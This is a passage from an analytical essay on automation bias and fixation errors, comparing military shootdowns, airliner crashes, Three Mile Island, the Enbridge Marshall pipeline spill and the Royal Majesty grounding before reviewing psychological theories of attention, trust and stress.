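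The ship's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently. Old replies stayed on the screen, and others did not match the tracks that the ship shared with other units. A Navy officer told reporters that the Aegis software was partly responsible and that other ships had the same problem (The War Zone, *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*). Link 16, the data network that connects ships and aircraft, was also unreliable. It had been down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

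A new shift took over in the ship's combat information centre while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. Observers aboard also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly". The investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

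This resembles an omission error, except that it led the crew to act. They saw no friendly reply on the screen and concluded that no friendly aircraft was there. If they had known that the equipment was faulty, they could have inferred very little from a missing reply. None of these news accounts makes clear whether Aegis or a person first identified the jets as missiles, so it is uncertain how far the crew were following a computer's judgement rather than making their own from incomplete data.

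The cruiser's crew had more information than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The investigators wrote of "multiple data points" that should have marked the jets as friendly. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that people across the carrier's group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". This is hard to assess from outside because the published accounts do not list the data points or give the time the captain had before he fired.

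One warning came at about the time of the first launch, when a lawyer on the strike group's staff saw friendly symbols on a track that others had identified as a cruise missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reported that the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute, so an order could have prevented the attack on the second jet only if it had come almost immediately.

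Other circumstances had left the crew with a poor understanding of the situation. Until shortly before the firing, they had limited the coverage of their main radar so that the ship's helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes, as The War Zone also reported.

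The investigators nevertheless judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". The 1988 investigators had excused the captain of the *Vincennes* because he acted reasonably on what he had been told. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), the investigators placed some of the blame across the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too heavily on the ship's technology.

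### Patriot and Aegis compared

The *Gettysburg* case complicates the contrast that Kahn and colleagues draw between the Army, which made automatic operation the default for Patriot, and the Navy, which prefers human decisions. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A ballistic missile leaves very little time for a decision, as the Army noted in its 2002 guidance for Patriot. On this account, the Patriot crews of 2003 trusted their system too much, while the crew of the *Vincennes* made too little use of theirs.

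The *Gettysburg* had the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025), a public-radio reporting project. The investigators found that her crew were inclined to trust their equipment, whereas the contrast, if it still holds, implies that they should have been inclined to distrust it. Aegis crews have now made serious errors both by trusting their equipment and by distrusting it, so the Navy's preference for human decisions cannot by itself explain which error a crew will make.

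The two services' instructions were also more alike than the contrast suggests. The Navy manual that warned sailors about faulty equipment told them to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply to an IFF query, but if time was short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." Patriot's software also treated a missing reply as evidence that an aircraft was hostile. A sailor could therefore distrust the equipment, as instructed, and still fire on a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

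Even without the *Gettysburg*, two systems would not be enough to support the conclusion. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado were in an isolated battery and believed a missile was coming at them, while the *Vincennes* had a large crew and was fighting gunboats near a civil airway. Any of these differences could have produced different errors. The inquiries also cannot be used to calculate an error rate for either practice, because they leave out the crews who got it right. A fair test would train crews differently on the same system and then show them the same tracks.

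The evidence is better for the narrower claim that Patriot training contributed to the Tornado's loss. The RAF Board and the Defense Science Board both criticised how crews were trained to trust the system, although both drew on the US Army's investigations and so were not fully independent. One researcher quoted by Kahn and colleagues argued that a semi-automatic system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic. But the RAF Board described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained. They had learned the Army's drill, which gave them little practice in questioning whether a missile symbol was correct.

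| Shootdown | Was the machine wrong? | Contrary data within reach | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Yes: the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile | Very little: no IFF reply and no data link; waiting would probably have corrected the label | About one minute |
| F/A-18 over Iraq, 2003 | Yes: the system classified it as a ballistic missile | Not public | Not public |
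| Flight 752, 2020 | Yes: a setup error rotated the display by 107 degrees; the operator judged the aircraft a threat | A flight clearance at the coordination centre, which he could not reach; possibly the wrong bearings of earlier flights | 45 seconds from detection to launch |
| F/A-18 in the Red Sea, 2024 | Partly: IFF and Link 16 were faulty; the source of the missile label is unclear | "Multiple data points", mostly unpublished | Enough to prevent it, according to the investigators; no figure published |

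## Airliner accidents

Airline pilots usually have longer to decide than air-defence crews, but they too have overlooked correct readings and trusted wrong ones. The evidence from airliner accidents is often better than it was for the *Vincennes*, where nobody had recorded the crew's internal voice circuits. Airliners record both flight data and cockpit sound, so investigators can compare what the pilots said with what their instruments showed at the same second.

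### Eastern Air Lines 401

Late on 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 was about to land at Miami when the green light that confirms the nose wheel is locked down failed to come on. The crew broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the Everglades while they looked into the problem. Eight minutes after they first reported it, the aircraft flew into the swamp, and 101 of the 176 people aboard died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973) lists the light's two burned-out bulbs as the only fault.

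| Local time | Seconds to impact | The aircraft | The crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:37:24 | 288 | The autopilot stops holding altitude and the aircraft loses 100 feet | The captain is sending the second officer below to look at the nose wheel |
| 23:39:32 | 160 | Engine power falls and the final descent begins | The two pilots are discussing the jammed light fitting |
| 23:40:38 | 94 | A half-second chime sounds at about 1,750 feet | Nobody mentions it |
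| 23:41:40 | 32 | The controller has just seen a reading of 900 feet | They answer his call and ask to turn back |
| 23:42:05 | 7 | The aircraft is turning left and still descending | The first officer says, "We did something to the altitude" |
| 23:42:10 | 2 | A low-height warning starts to beep | The captain has just asked what is happening |

The captain had ordered the autopilot on at 23:36:04, probably in a mode that holds a set altitude. A push of 15 to 20 pounds on the control column cancels altitude hold but leaves the autopilot on, and the autopilot then holds the angle of the nose instead. The investigators thought the captain might have leaned on the column as he turned to speak to the second officer. When altitude hold is canceled, a light goes out and the letters "ALT" disappear from each pilot's panel, but there is no alarm.

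The crew took about 30 seconds to correct an initial altitude loss of 100 feet. The longer descent began when someone pulled back the throttles. The NTSB believed that one or both pilots did this on purpose because the aircraft was flying faster than they wanted, and that they looked only at the airspeed. Reducing power would only have slowed the aircraft if altitude hold had been on, but it was off, so the aircraft descended. The pilots were therefore still checking one instrument while they assumed that the autopilot was holding the altitude. The altimeters, the vertical-speed indicators and the display of the nose's angle would all have shown the descent.

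The approach controller also had a correct altitude reading. He saw 900 feet on his radar display and asked the crew, "how are things comin' along out there?", but did not mention the altitude. He discounted the reading because his equipment sometimes showed wrong figures for up to three sweeps of the radar, and the crew's calm answer reassured him. His job at the time did not include keeping aircraft clear of the ground.

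The investigators considered two other explanations. The first was a brain tumour, found in a post-mortem, that could have narrowed the captain's side vision. His family and fellow pilots had noticed no difficulty, and the NTSB ruled it out as a cause. The second was a mismatch between the aircraft's two autopilot computers, which needed different forces to cancel altitude hold. With one of the autopilots engaged, a push between 15 and 20 pounds would have cancelled altitude hold while the first officer's panel still showed it as on. The NTSB could not establish which autopilot was in use, but thought it was probably the other one, in which case both panels were correct.

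The NTSB attributed the accident to the crew's failure to monitor their instruments during the last four minutes, because the landing-gear problem had distracted them. It also found that the captain had not made sure that one pilot was always watching the flight. The formal cause does not mention the autopilot, but the NTSB warned in its analysis that crews were coming to rely too much on such equipment. Eastern's rules had made matters worse by keeping pilots from using the autopilot mode that holds the angle of the nose, so this crew had little experience of how light a touch on the controls would change the aircraft's path.

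*Lockheed Model L-1011*, a later summary by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, attributes the accident to an "inadvertent autopilot disconnection". This is misleading, because the autopilot stayed on and lost only its altitude-hold function. It still followed the headings the crew set, which may have helped convince them that it was also holding their altitude.

Task fixation kept the crew looking at the light for so long, and they felt free to do so because they were relying on the autopilot. Pilots flying by hand could hardly have ignored the altitude for four minutes.

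### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 stalled on approach to Amsterdam's Schiphol airport and crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway. Nine of the 135 people aboard died, including all three pilots. The first officer was flying. He was new to the airline, so the captain was instructing him and a third pilot sat behind them as a safety observer.

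This time the automation was using false data. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. The left one read minus eight feet and did not register a fault. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used the left altimeter, while the autopilot that the crew had engaged used the right one, which was working.

The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) describes the following sequence. When the crew began their final descent, the autothrottle went into a mode that normally cuts the power just before touchdown, below 27 feet. The autopilot kept following the path to the runway, raising the nose further and further to keep enough lift as the aircraft slowed.

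| Local time | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 10:24:23 | 2,000 | 168 | The displays change to "RETARD" and the throttles move to idle |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 | Up to 169, then falling | The aircraft meets the normal path to the runway |
| About 10:25:04 | 1,000 | Above 159 | The captain calls out the height and continues |
| 10:25:23 | 750 | 144 | The speed drops below the value that the crew selected |
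| 10:25:38 | Not given | About 126 | The box around the airspeed turns amber and flashes |
| 10:25:47 | 460 | 107 | The control column shakes to warn of a stall |
| 10:25:56 | Below 420 | Not given | The throttles reach full power |
| 10:26:02 | Ground | Not given | The data recorder stops |

The captain's display showed a height of minus eight feet, while the first officer's showed the correct height. Both men could see the word "RETARD", the falling airspeed and the nose rising too high. They also knew the altimeter was faulty. The captain had said "radio altimeter" about ten minutes before the crash, when the false height set off a landing-gear alarm, and the safety pilot mentioned the fault again during the descent. But their manuals and training did not explain that this altimeter could close the throttles.

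The approach also made the fault harder to notice. Controllers had turned the aircraft towards the runway so close in and so high that it had to descend onto the normal path from above. The crew needed to descend and slow down at the same time, so they expected idle power. The Dutch Safety Board calculated that the aircraft behaved as they wanted for about 75 of the 100 seconds before the stall warning. After that, they would have had to notice that the power was not rising, which is hard because nothing changes to draw attention to it.

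The investigators could not fully explain the remaining 25 seconds. The captain and first officer were running through the landing checklist, just after several attempts to set the speed brakes, and the safety pilot was passing messages to and from the cabin crew. The Dutch Safety Board also criticised the speed display, because pilots have to read numbers on a moving strip, whereas they could see the needle's position on older round dials at a glance. Yet the captain read 500 feet off the right-hand side of his display when the left-hand side showed about 125 knots, 19 below the selected speed. He seems to have noticed only the figure he was looking for.

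The crew could still have saved the aircraft when the control column first shook to warn of a stall. In simulator tests, applying full power at that point was enough. The first officer probably pushed the throttles about halfway forward, but the captain took over the controls at that moment, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the throttles back to idle. Nobody selected full power until nine seconds after the warning. By then the aircraft had stalled with 400 to 450 feet of height left, and recovering from a full stall takes 500 to 800 feet.

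Commentators disagree about how much of this was the crew's fault. The researcher Sidney Dekker, in his *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009) for the Dutch inquiry, treats the crash as an "automation surprise", in which the equipment did something its users had not expected. James Albright, who discusses accidents on his website, complains that the investigators blamed Boeing and wrote about the pilots "as if they were bystanders". That is unfair to the official report, which names the failure to watch the airspeed as a cause, finds that the captain should have abandoned the landing, and addresses only four of its eleven recommendations to Boeing.

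Albright's underlying objection is stronger. The surprise explains the closed throttles, but pilots have to watch their airspeed on every approach, whatever the automation is doing. Boeing had relied on them to do this. In 2004 it reviewed two incidents in which a false height had put the autothrottle into the same mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet, and concluded that pilots had enough warning to recover. Two similar incidents shortly before the crash also ended safely. These cases suggest that crews normally catch the fault, though probably less reliably on an approach where idle power looks right and all three pilots are busy.

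The crash is a better example of people trusting a machine that was wrong than the 2003 Tornado shootdown is, because the Patriot crew had almost nothing to check their computer against, while these pilots had correct airspeeds in front of them. It is less clear whether the pilots were complacent, because they were neglecting the speed to do other work that the landing required.

### Air France 447

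An Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. The captain was out of the cockpit and two co-pilots were at the controls when the autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05 UTC, leaving them to fly the aircraft manually.

The A330 calculates its airspeed from pressure measured by pitot probes on the outside of the fuselage. Ice crystals had probably blocked them, so the measured speeds no longer agreed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to "alternate law", a mode with fewer automatic protections. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), French investigators (the BEA) concluded that "inappropriate control inputs" then destabilised the flight path. The aircraft stalled, and the co-pilots did not act on the stall warning.

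The speeds disagreed only temporarily. Airlines have a procedure for disagreeing speeds, which relies on the angle of the nose and the engine power because neither depends on the pitot probes. The co-pilots could have seen from the same readings that they were raising the nose too far. BEA's *Final Report* (2012) lists the crew's failure to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure, and their delay in noticing that the aircraft had left its flight path, among the events leading to the accident.

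Both bad outcomes in the table of right and wrong computers apply here. The speed displays were wrong for a time, but the stall warning was right whenever it sounded. A pilot whose speed display has just failed has some reason to doubt a warning about flying too slowly, although the A330 calculates that warning from the angle at which the air meets the wing. The warning also stopped at times while the aircraft was still stalled, because the computers rejected data measured at very low speeds. The co-pilots could have taken this silence as a sign of recovery.

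The Turkish Airlines autothrottle kept working on bad data and gave the crew no fault message. The Air France autopilot disconnected when its data became unreliable, which was safer in principle, but two surprised pilots then had to fly by hand while diagnosing the fault. The Dutch Safety Board asked Boeing and the regulators to consider an alarm for low airspeed. Such an alarm would help more with the Turkish Airlines problem, because the Air France crew already had a warning and needed to know which information to trust and what to do.

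### Continuing an approach

At 1,000 feet, the Turkish Airlines captain did not need to understand the altimeter fault to know that he should abandon the landing. His airline's rules required this in poor visibility if the approach was not "stabilised" by that height, meaning that it met a list of conditions. He called out the height and continued, although his approach failed four of the conditions: the flaps were not in their landing position, the engine power was too low, the speed was too high and the crew had not finished the checklist.

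This looks like a plan continuation error, which many other crews have also made. The Dutch Safety Board cites Flight Safety Foundation research from the late 1990s that found many landings from approaches that were not fully stabilised. Often the checklist was incomplete or the engine power was wrong. The pilots kept asking themselves whether they could still make the landing work, instead of deciding by the formal criteria.

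Judith Orasanu and Ute Fischer, in 1997 work that the Dutch investigators also used, explained that strong signs that all is well tend to arrive early, while signs against the plan come later and are weaker and more ambiguous. The Turkish Airlines crew had handled the awkward turn towards the runway well, had the landing gear down early, and were descending and slowing as they intended. The signs against the plan were one word on a display and then a number that kept falling after it should have stopped.

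A fixed rule helps because the crew does not have to weigh this evidence. But a captain who has landed safely from many untidy approaches may see the rule as a formality. The Dutch Safety Board thought it likely that this captain saw no danger in continuing. Abandoning a landing does not by itself make a crew safe. The Eastern Air Lines crew abandoned theirs as soon as one light failed to come on, then crashed because nobody was watching the altitude.

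Researchers have pooled accident reports to find out how common such errors are. The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers accidents from 1978 to 1990, of which there were 37 according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The NTSB studied the crews' working conditions as well as their errors, because it recognised that faults elsewhere in the aviation system might have led to those errors.

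NASA researchers reviewed NTSB reports of accidents attributed to crew error and concluded that nearly half involved interruptions, distractions or preoccupation with one task to the exclusion of another. In one example, almost the reverse of the Eastern Air Lines crash, the crew of a DC-9 were so absorbed in an unstabilised approach that they landed without noticing that their wheels were still up.

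Task fixation looks common in accidents under NASA's broad definition but rare under Mica Endsley's narrow one. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, reproduces a table in which Endsley classified the errors of pilots and air traffic controllers in 14 accidents. In 12 of them, someone failed to take in important information, sometimes because it was hard to detect or missing. Endsley attributed five at least partly to distraction or a heavy workload, but only one to a narrowing of attention, the category closest to task fixation. She also listed over-reliance on defaults in one.

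People who classify errors after a crash know how the flight ended. The Dutch Safety Board warned that investigators who know the outcome was bad look for bad decisions to explain it.

Pooled accident reports, like inquiries into single accidents, leave out the flights that ended safely, so they cannot show how dangerous it is to continue. At Schiphol, for example, controllers were giving a similarly short approach to more than half of the aircraft landing on the same runway.

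## Accidents in control rooms and on a ship's bridge

The operators of a nuclear reactor and an oil pipeline, and the officers of a cruise ship, misunderstood what was happening for between two hours and a day and a half. These accidents suggest that haste is not the main cause of such mistakes, although it could account for many of those made by air-defence crews and airline pilots, who often had only minutes to notice them.

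### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then failed to close. Water escaped through it for two hours and 22 minutes, and part of the reactor core melted.

A light on their panel led the operators to think the valve had closed. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the light showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve. The plant had added the light to prevent this confusion after the valve stuck open in an incident a year earlier.

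BTW Media lists other signs of a leak: an unusually hot drain pipe, falling pressure in the cooling system, and rising radiation and a filling sump in the building around the reactor. The operators had an ordinary explanation for the hot pipe, since it often ran hot because a valve leaked slightly, and the relief valve had just released steam into it.

Operators had no direct measurement of the water around the core. They judged how full the cooling system was from the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that normally holds a cushion of steam above the water. This reading was accurate, but it was also the most misleading. The open valve was at the top of the tank, so the level there rose while the system as a whole was losing water.

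About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically started replacing the lost water. The operators saw the water level in the tank rising and cut the pumps back within three minutes. The Commission described them as conditioned to hold the level at a set value. They feared that the tank would fill completely, leaving no steam cushion to control the pressure.

The operators therefore made both kinds of error. They trusted a misleading light, and they overrode a safety system that was working correctly. The override did more harm, because the plant would have suffered little damage if they had left the pumps running.

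The plant's emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not warn the operators that water would keep escaping until they closed a backup valve in the same pipe. According to the Commission, the federal regulator had also paid too little attention to leaks of this size, concentrating on large pipe breaks instead.

It is unclear who worked out the problem. One operator credited a supervisor who had arrived for the next shift with suggesting that the crew close the backup valve. But the same operator also testified that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try.

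### The pipeline at Marshall

On the evening of 25 July 2010, an Enbridge oil pipeline burst in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan. Staff operating it from a control room in Edmonton, Canada, did not recognise the rupture for more than 17 hours. NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) puts the spill at 843,444 gallons. The staff pumped 81% of that into the broken pipe during two restarts the next morning.

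The leak alarm came from software that calculated how much oil should be flowing through each section of the pipeline and compared the result with flow-meter readings. It therefore detected missing oil, which can have a harmless cause. If the pressure in a pipeline falls too low, some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap in the liquid. Operators call this column separation. Until they pump in enough oil to fill the gap, more oil enters the pipe than leaves it.

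Enbridge's staff found an innocent explanation for almost every sign of the rupture.

| Local time in Michigan | Sign of the rupture | How staff explained it |
|---|---|---|
| 17:58 | Pressure collapses at the Marshall pump station, which shuts itself down | A planned shutdown of the line, then in its last minute |
| 18:03 | A leak alarm of the most serious grade | Column separation; the alarm clears when the oil stops flowing |
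| 04:12 to 05:03 | Repeated leak alarms; pressure after Marshall stays at or below 3 pounds per square inch, against 486 before the rupture | Oil had drained out of the pipe overnight and they were refilling it |
| 07:20 to 07:52 | More leak alarms; pressure stays at or below 4 pounds per square inch | Severe column separation, which needs more pumping |
| 10:16 | The day shift reports the evening's pressure drop to a regional manager | A fault in the computer or the instruments |

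The diagnosis of column separation was hard to disprove. Staff knew that vapour in the line made the leak software unreliable, so once an analyst had blamed vapour, they could dismiss every further alarm as a software fault. A burst pipe also resembles column separation in the software's output, because the escaping oil leaves a gap. The analysts may well have been right that the column had separated and wrong only about the cause.

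Other evidence counted more clearly against a harmless gap in the oil. Column separation usually happens on high ground, but the land around Marshall is fairly flat. During the first restart, oil was entering the line at 396,000 gallons an hour, but only 71,062 gallons had reached the far end after almost an hour. Enbridge's procedures required operators to treat a difference of more than 10% as a confirmed leak.

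Enbridge already had a rule against this mistake. In 1991 its controllers had attributed alarms from another burst pipeline to column separation and faulty instruments, and kept pumping for more than an hour. The company then told staff to shut down a line if they could not explain abnormal readings within ten minutes.

On the night of the Marshall spill, a shift leader instead used a draft procedure that started counting the ten minutes only after the pipe should have refilled, which he estimated would take about 20 minutes. He therefore based the pumping time on the diagnosis that was in doubt, and the operator pumped for nearly an hour.

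Some of the staff suspected a leak. The night operator told a colleague at the Sarnia terminal, where the line ends, that either the pipe had drained or "I'm leaking." The colleague later said he had raised the possibility of a leak with both shift leaders and the night analyst, who dismissed it. After the second restart failed, the night operator said something felt wrong, and then his shift ended.

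The operator had the authority to stop the line, but he and his superiors deferred to the analyst. Under his written instructions, the analyst was supposed to report that the software was unreliable and leave the decision to the operator. But the control room expected him to call each alarm "valid" or "false", and he called this one false. He told investigators that checking the pressures for a leak was the operator's job, so each man could assume that the other had ruled out a leak.

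The NTSB criticised Enbridge for training control room staff separately when they had to work as a team. Operators practised recognising leaks on a simulator that did not produce the software's leak alarms. They had learned to recognise a leak from pressure changes but had no practice in weighing those changes against an alarm.

Experience also gave controllers reason to doubt leak alarms. In Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, the pipeline expert Richard Kuprewicz estimated that 99 in 100 are false. At that rate, a controller would be right to doubt a single alarm, but this one kept returning, together with low pressure and missing oil. Staff had blamed column separation for only three alarms on this line in the previous year, none near Marshall.

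The night shift had partly blamed the low pressure on a pump station that was out of service. The day operator doubted this because he had started the line without that station before. He looked back through the records and found the sudden pressure drop from the previous evening.

The shift leader asked the regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the pipe. The manager thought it unnecessary, arguing that people would have smelled a rupture and phoned. Residents had been phoning the emergency services about a smell since 21:25 the night before, but their reports had not reached the control room. The manager agreed to a third restart. At 11:17, before it began, a worker from a gas company rang to report oil in a creek, and staff began closing valves within a minute.

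### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground east of Nantucket Island on 10 June 1995 while sailing from Bermuda to Boston. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) estimates the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

The error had begun the day before, about 52 minutes after the ship left port, when the antenna cable of its GPS receiver came loose and the receiver switched to dead reckoning. It then estimated the ship's position from its speed and heading, without allowing for wind or current. The autopilot steered by these estimates for more than 33 hours while, according to the NTSB, wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest.

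The receiver gave a short chirp when it lost the satellite signal, and its small screen could show abbreviations for dead reckoning and for the lack of a valid satellite position. The main display gave the officers no such warning. According to the shipping magazine Professional Mariner, the receiver sent satellite and dead-reckoned positions with the same identifying code, so the autopilot could not tell them apart.

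The autopilot also had an alarm, which NTSB investigators found was set to sound when two estimates of the ship's position differed by 200 metres. One estimate came from the receiver, and the autopilot calculated the other by dead reckoning. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, the two estimates agreed however far the ship drifted, so the drift did not set off the alarm.

The ship was drifting by about half a mile an hour on average, so a comparison with its true position would have set off the alarm within about a quarter of an hour. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a similar problem, because their unanswered IFF query mostly repeated evidence the computer had already used.

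The officers interpreted what they saw to match the false position. On the last evening, the chief officer picked up a buoy on radar roughly where he expected one marking the route to Boston. It was a different buoy, and glare from the setting sun kept him from reading its markings. The second officer, who took over the watch, never saw the next buoy on the route but told the master that he had. He said afterwards that the GPS had shown the ship on course.

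The chief officer had misread an ambiguous sighting, a fair example of scenario fulfilment. The second officer did more to hide the problem by giving the master a false confirmation. The second officer also failed to pass on a lookout's sighting of high red lights. According to Professional Mariner, when a lookout reported "blue and white water dead ahead", the second officer acknowledged it but took no action. The ship lurched soon afterwards.

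The master then increased the radar's range and saw the coast of Nantucket about ten miles away. He also noticed that the GPS position disagreed with the one from Loran-C, an older radio navigation system on board. The officers could have compared the two systems at any time during the voyage.

This is a much clearer case of automation bias than the Tornado shootdown, because the officers had an independent source and plenty of time to consult it. The NTSB nevertheless linked their performance to "error-inducing deficiencies" in the design of the bridge equipment and to poor layout of its displays. The officers relied on one source because the equipment presented it as a satellite position and nothing was obviously wrong with it.

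### Alarm floods and Milford Haven

At Marshall, the staff could have considered each leak alarm in turn, but in an *alarm flood*, alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. An alarm flood occurred at a Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. A lightning storm disrupted the plant in the morning, and about five hours later escaping hydrocarbons exploded, injuring 26 people.

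Staff had been pumping liquid into a vessel that could not empty because its outlet valve was shut. The control system showed the valve as open, the reverse of the error at Three Mile Island. The Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also blames screens that gave no overview of the process. With an overview, operators could have compared the flow into the vessel with the flow out. The report adds that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down, which looks like a plan continuation error.

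In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms. Split equally, that was a new alarm for each operator about every five seconds. Engineers commonly consider an alarm flood to begin when one operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes. These two were each receiving about 125 every ten minutes. An operator who spent 15 seconds on each alarm would have dealt with only a third of his share and had no time for anything else.

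Operators in this position will miss correct alarms even if they trust every one, so advice about how far to trust the computer is of little use to them. They need fewer alarms, ranked by importance. The operators at Three Mile Island faced more than 100 alarms in the first few minutes and could not suppress the unimportant ones. Enbridge used the same sound for every alarm, whatever its urgency.

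Adding an alarm after each accident can make the next accident harder to manage. According to pipeline industry guidance quoted in the NTSB's Marshall report, too many alarms damage a system's credibility and "may create complacency". A low-airspeed alarm might have saved the Turkish Airlines crew at Schiphol, but it would be less useful in a cockpit where several other alarms were already sounding.

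### Slow and fast accidents compared

The crew of the *Vincennes* had about seven minutes from first detecting the airliner, the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute, and the Iranian operator took 45 seconds to fire at Flight 752. In the slower accidents, people had at least 20 times as long as the *Vincennes* crew.

| Accident | How long the error lasted | When people settled on the wrong explanation | What ended it |
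|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 2 hours 22 minutes | Within about five minutes | The crew closed a backup valve |
| Milford Haven | Up to about 5 hours | No single moment | The explosion |
| Marshall | 17 hours 19 minutes | Within seven minutes | A phone call from a gas worker |
| *Royal Majesty* | More than 33 hours | They never questioned the position | The grounding |

These errors can clearly occur without time pressure. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* trusted a machine that was wrong for more than a day on a routine voyage, and Enbridge's staff disregarded correct alarms on two successive shifts.

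Although these accidents lasted for hours, people made some of the most important judgements quickly. The operators at Three Mile Island cut back the pumps in the first five minutes, while alarms sounded. At Marshall, the first analyst blamed column separation two minutes after the leak alarm. Haste may have contributed to both decisions, but it can hardly explain why nobody reversed them over the following hours. Enbridge's staff had more than two hours between their two restarts and spent part of that time discussing the problem with a supervisor.

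A flood of alarms can leave an operator with seconds for each decision, even when the fault began hours earlier. In the last 11 minutes at Milford Haven, the two operators had less time for each alarm than the Patriot crew had for their one symbol.

Extra time seems to have helped mainly when it brought in new people or new information. The day operator at Marshall noticed the pressure drop because he went back to the original records. The night operator was also new to the situation, but he did not hear about the evening's alarms at the handover and did not question the low pressure he found. A newcomer who hears only the previous shift's conclusion is unlikely to correct it.

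Whether waiting helps also depends on which action is safe. Waiting was dangerous for the Patriot crew because the missile could have been real. Enbridge's staff could stop pumping at little risk, and keeping the line shut would have kept most of the oil out of the wetland. The company's old ten-minute rule was sensible because staff needed to act sooner on an unexplained alarm.

Haste can still make such errors more likely, but these four cases cannot show by how much, because accident reports leave out the operators who used their extra hours to find a fault.

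## Theories of over-reliance and fixation

Psychologists have offered four main explanations for errors that haste cannot fully account for, like those of Enbridge's staff and the officers of the *Royal Majesty*. These are competing demands on attention, misplaced trust, stress, and the way experienced people recognise situations. More than one can apply to the same accident, but they predict errors under different conditions.

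### Attention

In their 2010 review of complacency and automation bias, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey trace both to limited attention. People with several tasks have to neglect something, and the automated task is the obvious choice because it usually goes well unattended. If they skip a check and nothing goes wrong, they are a little more likely to skip the next one. When they notice a failure, they go back to checking for a while.

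On this account, errors should be most common when several tasks compete for attention and the aid has worked steadily for a long time. People should stay more alert with an aid that visibly varies in quality, even though it is a worse aid.

The attention theory easily explains omission errors, because someone who has stopped looking at a gauge will miss what it shows. Commission errors are harder to explain, since some people look at the contrary data and still follow the aid. Parasuraman and Manzey suggest that such people look without taking in what they see. The Turkish Airlines captain may have done this when he read 500 feet off a display that also showed his speed falling. But if both looking and not looking count as lapses of attention, eye-movement records cannot easily refute the theory.

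Skitka and her colleague Kathleen Mosier had earlier emphasised mental shortcuts and shared responsibility. Following an aid saves effort, and people may work less hard when the aid seems to share the job, as they sometimes do in a team. Parasuraman and Manzey still treat both as reasons why attention drifts away from the other evidence.

### Trust

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See put trust at the centre of their account of how people rely on automation. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation where the person is uncertain and vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour. For example, an operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether the operator relies on the aid.

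Trust is well *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do. People who trust a system too much tend to misuse it, and people who trust it too little tend not to use it, like the paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. Trust should also have good *resolution*, changing noticeably when the automation's capability changes. Resolution is poor if an operator trusts an aid that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time.

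Lee and See add that people should trust each part of a system according to how well that part works, which they call *functional specificity*. The Turkish Airlines pilots knew that an altimeter was faulty but didn't know that the autothrottle depended on it, so they had no reason to distrust the autothrottle.

The trust account predicts that people check an aid less as they trust it more. This is hard to reconcile with Skitka's study, in which students underestimated their aid's reliability but most still followed its wrong instructions.

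Matching trust to reliability is also not enough when the base rate is low. In the earlier example of an aid that sorts aircraft, an operator whose trust matched the aid's 94% reliability would have been 94% confident in each "hostile" label, even though most of those labels were wrong.

### Stress

In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that people use fewer cues as they become more aroused, for example by fear. They drop the least relevant cues first, so moderate arousal can improve their performance on the main task. If arousal keeps rising, they start to drop cues they need.

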